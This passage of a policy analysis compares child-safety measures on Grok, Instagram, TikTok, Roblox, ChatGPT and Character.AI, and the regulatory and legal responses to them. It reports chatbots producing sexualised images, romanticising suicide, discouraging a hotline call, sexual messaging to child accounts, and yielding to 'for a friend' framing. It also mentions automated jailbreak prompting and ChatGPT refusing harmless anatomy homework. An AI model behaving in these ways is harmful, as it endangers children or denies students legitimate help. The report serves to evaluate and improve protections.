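According to its update of 3 February, Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, three or four days before the first restriction. It opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and X announced the stronger restrictions two days later. Authorities in several other countries, including France, India, Malaysia and Brazil, were also investigating by then. Ofcom (2026) called the new measures "a welcome development" but continued its investigation.

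The timing suggests that the threat of enforcement mattered, though public anger was growing at the same time and may have had the same effect. The block by country is stronger evidence, because xAI applied it only where the images were illegal. The law can't fully explain xAI's response, since the restriction on Grok's X account applied worldwide, including in places where such images may have been legal. X also had a commercial reason to hesitate. On 6 January its head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

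Regulators have been much slower to reach decisions than X was to announce fixes. British law covers services on which users share content with each other, and on 3 February Ofcom determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom's investigation therefore covers X but not private use of Grok's separate app. Ofcom ran its own audit of X and Grok using test accounts in February and March, but its October update doesn't include failure rates.

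That update, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), narrows the case to illegal content and does not decide whether X broke the law. If Ofcom decides that X did, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. During the investigation, Ofcom also found that some accounts without a verified age could see pornography that X was supposed to block, and X fixed this immediately after Ofcom raised it. Ofcom says the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

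The European Commission opened its own investigation in early 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. It had not reached a decision by 3 December. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) argues that X should have considered Grok in its risk assessments before the scandal, but none of its three annual reports mentioned the chatbot as a risk. One rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

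By June, Canada's privacy commissioner had preliminarily found that xAI may have broken the law by not building in proper safeguards from the start, and had seen no evidence yet that the new restrictions worked. In the United States, the main action was a series of lawsuits filed much later. Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). New Mexico followed on 1 December, suing Musk personally as well as his companies and alleging that they had ignored warnings from staff (MadRobot, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself*). No court has ruled on these claims. SpaceX, now the parent company, had told investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal claims, including some about Grok.

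Since 2 December, the EU has also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban covers tools built for this purpose and systems that companies put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The rule on reasonable measures matters more for Grok, a general chatbot, and could apply to the private app that Ofcom can't reach. Vergnolle doubts that another law will help if regulators don't enforce the ones they have. The ban's effect will also depend heavily on what regulators accept as "reasonable", and the refusals by OpenAI, Google and Meta in the Reuters test offer one possible standard.

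## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Across the nine cases, the protections that did best applied automatically and enforced a simple rule. Those that did worst needed someone to set them up or depended on judgments about what people meant. Nobody can rank the cases by how much harm the fixes prevented, because almost no one has measured it.

| Case | Trigger | Type of feature | Coverage | Best measure of whether it works | Circumvention | Effect on harm measured? |
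|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break reminders and time limits | Leaked Meta documents; state investigation of TikTok | Opt-in reminder (Instagram); default prompt (TikTok) | 1.8% of Instagram's teenagers while opt-in; TikTok unknown | Teenagers' time on TikTok fell 1.4% | Users can ignore both; rate unknown | No |
| Instagram Teen Accounts | Criticism of Instagram; hearing on a child safety bill | Default teen mode | Unknown; 97% of US users recognised as 13–15 keep it | 9 or 10 of 29 Instagram tools passed a 2026 audit, depending on the account of it | Unknown | No |
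| Self-harm and eating disorder filters | Molly Russell's death | Content filters | All accounts, in principle | Instagram removed none of 85 test posts | Misspellings and codes; rate unknown | No |
| Parental dashboards | Leaked Meta documents; exploitation cases on Discord | Opt-in, for parent and teenager together | Under 1% on Snapchat and Discord in early 2024; Instagram unknown | Unknown | Teenagers can refuse; rate unknown | No |
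| Roblox age checks | Lawsuits over grooming | Compulsory check before chat | 64% of daily users checked; the rest can't chat | Average error of 1.4 years for under-18s | Borrowed or bought accounts; rate unknown | No |
| Loot box labels and playtime limits | *Battlefront II*; Chinese state media's attacks on *Honor of Kings* | Labels, odds and consent; legal time limits | 23.5% of leading British games with loot boxes mentioned them in the store | Heavy play in China did not fall, all ages together | Adults' accounts; rate unknown | No |
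| ChatGPT | Raine lawsuit | Opt-in alerts; age prediction; default teen mode | Linked families unknown; software once missed about 12% of minors | 74% of replies that needed a health or crisis resource gave one | Accounts with an adult age stayed in the adult version for a week | No |
| Character.AI | Setzer lawsuit | Removal of open-ended chat for minors | Users identified as minors; share of all minors unknown | Unknown | A false age worked for a television crew; rate unknown | No |
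| Grok | Surge of sexualised images | Limit on the image tool for everyone | All users of Grok's X account; at first not the app or website | About 3% of public image conversations still abusive | Unknown | Partly, by counting images |

Grok is the exception in the last column because it posted its images in public, where outsiders could count them, but no study used the same method before and after the restrictions. Testers have found ways around most of the other features, but they can't tell how many people use these workarounds.

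### Five explanations of success

Nine cases are too few for statistical analysis, and most of them combine several features. But a single case that doesn't fit an explanation can still show where that explanation stops applying.

The evidence most clearly supports turning features on by default. Take a Break reached 1.8% of teenagers while it was opt-in, and the dashboards on Snapchat and Discord reached even fewer. TikTok's 60-minute prompt is the exception, because it was on by default and barely changed how long teenagers stayed. Adam Mosseri's testimony about Take a Break suggests a reason. He told the court that "most teens didn't want it," according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). If he is right, turning a reminder on by default mainly shows it to teenagers who will dismiss it. A default does much more for private accounts, because they need no further cooperation from the teenager.

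In the 2026 audit of four platforms, a feature could pass only if it was on by default or easy to activate, according to Northeastern University. Laura Edelson called safe defaults the "number one lesson" of the results, but the audit is weaker support for defaults than it looks because the test itself favoured them.

Character.AI provides the strongest case for removing a function instead of adding safeguards to it. In *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, Harrison Dupré (2026) writes that reporters found many characters devoted to suicide on the app shortly after Megan Garcia sued. Some had profiles promising "suicide prevention" but drew users into roleplay that romanticised suicide, and one discouraged a tester from contacting a hotline. In tests, the later teen model still produced a harmful interaction about every five minutes. Removing open-ended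 chat ended that risk for the minors the company could identify.

Grok doesn't fit this explanation well. xAI kept the image tool but filtered its output on X, and abuse there almost certainly fell sharply. The difference may be that a sexualised picture is harmful by itself, so software has something specific to detect, unlike when a user slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot.

Cost to the company explains some refusals well. Instagram's managers rejected a default reminder because of the "tradeoff to core metrics", and British game publishers mostly ignored a consent rule that could have cut their sales. Roblox doesn't fit this pattern, because it kept its age checks despite losing users and market value. Its daily users fell from around 152 million to 132 million between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and its shares lost 18% in a day, according to Biometric Update's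 *Roblox shows off Persona age estimation as it launches age-based accounts*. Mobilegamer.biz reports another fall of 19% in after-hours trading when the October results came out. Roblox had other problems at the time, so the checks don't explain all of these losses, and lawsuits may have made dropping the checks look more expensive than keeping them.

The cost of a safety feature to the company matters most where the harm and the revenue come from the same behaviour, as with endless scrolling or loot boxes. If a time limit doesn't reduce the company's revenue, it probably isn't reducing the time people spend. The same reasoning doesn't apply to private accounts or blocks on strangers' messages, which can protect teenagers without reducing the time they spend on the app.

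Knowing the user's age made a large difference on ChatGPT. The chatbot refused every request for sexual roleplay from accounts registered to teenagers, but its age prediction left testers who gave their age as 19 in the adult version. Character.AI's chatbots wrote sexual messages to accounts with children's birthdays, so knowing a user's age helps little when the protections that rely on it are weak. Grok's restriction on X did not require knowing users' ages.

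An age check can also fail after it gets the age right, because the verified account can be sold to someone else. FlowingData (2026) quotes a Wired report that people were advertising age-verified Roblox accounts for children as young as nine on eBay, some for as little as $4. Under Roblox's rules, an adult with such an account could chat with strangers aged up to 15. The advertisements don't show how many accounts sold, but $4 would deter hardly anyone.

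The evidence from loot boxes on outside pressure is mixed. Leading games disclosed odds more often in South Korea, where regulators fine companies, than in Britain, where the rules were voluntary. Belgium went further and declared paid loot boxes illegal, but most leading games there still sold them because nobody enforced the ban. Enforcement also can't make a weak measure effective. If a regulator made every company show TikTok's 60-minute prompt, teenagers could still keep scrolling.

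Courts have begun to apply this pressure to chatbots too. In August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers, including some that involve AI chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

The five explanations mostly complement each other because they apply to different stages, so no single one covers all nine cases. Cost and legal pressure mostly affect whether a company introduces a protection at all. Defaults and age checks affect who gets it, and the choice between removing a function and adding safeguards to it affects what happens to those people afterwards.

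### Three kinds of failure

A safety feature may not work, it may work but reach few people, or it may work but its users may go somewhere else. A remedy for one of these problems can be useless against another, or make it worse.

Instagram's bullying tools are the clearest example of features that don't work. Companies need to improve such features' detection, simplify their rules or remove the functions they guard. Extending the features to more accounts would expose more users to the same faults. When Ersoz and colleagues tested ChatGPT's parental controls, for example, the chatbot refused to help with some harmless anatomy homework, and a wider rollout of the same filter would deny that help to more students. TikTok's time limit also belongs in this group, although it functioned as described.

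Few parents use parental dashboards. Adding more detail to the dashboards won't help families that don't use them, and those families may include the ones who most need help. According to Bitdefender, critics worry that teenagers at risk will refuse to link their ChatGPT accounts to a parent's.

The usual remedy for low uptake is to turn a feature on by default, but OpenAI can't alert a parent it doesn't know about. Teenagers whose parents are unknown to OpenAI have to rely on the chatbot's replies and any other protections that work without a parent.

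Roblox's chat rules could fail in another way, because players who meet in a game can keep talking in a different app. Stricter rules on Roblox might push more of them to other apps. Matching rules on other services would help, whether they come from a law or from a settlement like Meta's. Companies could also offer a safer version of what users came for, as Character.AI tried to do with Stories.

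There is little good evidence on how often users switch to other apps. Meta claimed that restricted teenagers do, but gave no figures. In Australia, under-16s' use of AI chatbots did not change significantly after the social media ban. Researchers could learn much more by collecting screen-time records from the same teenagers' phones before and after a restriction.

ChatGPT's alerts may have all three problems. Some explicit conversations produced no alert, OpenAI hasn't said how many families have linked accounts, and a teenager can use the chatbot without logging in. The order of repairs matters because if OpenAI signs up more parents before it fixes missed and late alerts, more of them will take the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong.

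### Limits of the evidence

Campaigners chose many of the tests. Heat Initiative supported both Instagram audits and the 50-hour test of Character.AI, and a group that wants stricter laws has a reason to look where it expects failures. Companies have the opposite incentive, and their best-known figures share a flaw:

| Company figure | Who or what it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Over 90% kept Take a Break on | Teenagers who never turned it on |
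| 97% of 13- to 15-year-olds stay in Teen Accounts' restrictions | Children whom Meta takes for adults |
| 99.7% of self-harm content found before a user reports it | Posts that neither software nor users caught |
| 84% of parents who used YouTube's supervised accounts say the tools give them confidence | Parents who never used them |

All four could be accurate, but each leaves out the people or posts that the protection missed. Averaging them with the campaigners' failure rates wouldn't give a fair estimate, because the two sides measured different things.

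Scandals also distort comparisons over time. Companies tend to release a fix when the harm, or at least the reporting of it, is near its peak, and some of the harm would have faded anyway. This probably makes Grok's restrictions look more effective than they were, since part of the January surge was a craze. The selection of cases may instead make safety features in general look worse than they are, since all nine became well known because something went wrong, and features that prevented trouble without attracting attention are missing.

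Results are hard to compare over time because products and tests both keep changing. Campaigners judged 53% of 1,200 ChatGPT responses to simulated teenagers harmful in August 2025, before OpenAI added its fixes, according to *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH). CCDH's October 2026 test put the share at 41%, but some of the gap may come from the tests, since the later figure covers only first answers to deliberately difficult questions.

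Most of these audits also measured whether a feature worked, not whether children were better off.

### How chatbots differ from feeds and games

*A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that AI companies have added safeguards somewhat faster than social media companies did. OpenAI introduced its teen mode about four years after launching ChatGPT, while Instagram's came 12 years after Meta bought the app. But speed helps only if the measures suit the product, and the experts interviewed for the article doubt that the protections in Meta's settlement transfer easily to AI.

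Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, argues that a two-hour daily limit is hard to justify for a chatbot that teenagers also use for tutoring. Schoolwork and looking things up are the most common uses among American teenagers, and about 12% have turned to a chatbot for emotional support or advice. Kreps's objection is strong against a limit that closes the whole app, but a limit can cover only some features. Meta's settlement leaves direct messages open at night, and a chatbot could likewise keep homework help available while turning off companion characters.

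In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues more broadly against copying social media rules. Ambrose considers age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans ineffective, and prefers transparency, targeted safeguards and better parental controls. The record of filters and age checks gives this view some support. The evidence for parental controls is much weaker. They had the lowest uptake of any protection in the nine cases, so they seem a poor basis for policy.

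A chatbot company can change its model, or the instructions the model follows, for every user at once. Social media companies can change their ranking software just as quickly, but a chatbot company has more control over the content because its own model writes the answers, whereas other people write social media posts. Mistakes in a chatbot update also reach every user at once. One of the models OpenAI released in August 2026 did worse in simulated conversations about self-harm than the model it replaced.

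A chatbot can also respond to context, which a list of blocked words can't do. It can explain anatomy to a student, or ask a user who mentions pills whether they have taken any. Ersoz and colleagues recommend that when a child's question is plausibly educational, chatbots rewrite the answer to suit the child's age instead of refusing. But much of the context comes from users, who can make it up. In CCDH's test, ChatGPT refused some requests, then answered them when the tester said they were "for a friend" or "for a presentation".

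A chatbot's answers also vary from one try to the next, so it may refuse a question several times and then answer it. By contrast, a stranger who can't see a private Instagram account's posts today normally won't be able to see them tomorrow. Ersoz and colleagues cite research in which one AI model kept rewriting a prompt until another model broke its rules, often in fewer than 20 attempts. Children don't usually run software like that, but according to the same paper, they repeat themselves, appeal to sympathy and present requests as homework or stories.

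This variation makes a clean test result less reassuring. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to 3% of a certain kind of question, and each try is independent. Its chance of getting through 100 tries without a mistake is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. So an auditor who sees no failures in 100 tries can be fairly confident only that the true rate is below 3%. If teenagers asked 100,000 such questions a week, the chatbot could still give them up to 3,000 dangerous answers.

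Harm that builds up within a private conversation is even harder to test for. Feeds can do cumulative damage too, as Molly Russell's did, but a researcher can scroll through a feed and count the posts. A conversation depends on what the user writes, and no other user is there to report it. The chatbot can also prolong the conversation. In CCDH's test, 47% of the harmful responses suggested what to ask next, and some of these suggestions encouraged the user to go further into the subject.

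Most tests grade replies one at a time or with little of the conversation before them. Ersoz and colleagues gave the model that judged ChatGPT's answers only the two previous turns as context, and they list longer conversations as future work. This method can catch instructions for self-harm, but it would miss a teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot over several weeks, which was one of the main allegations against Character.AI.
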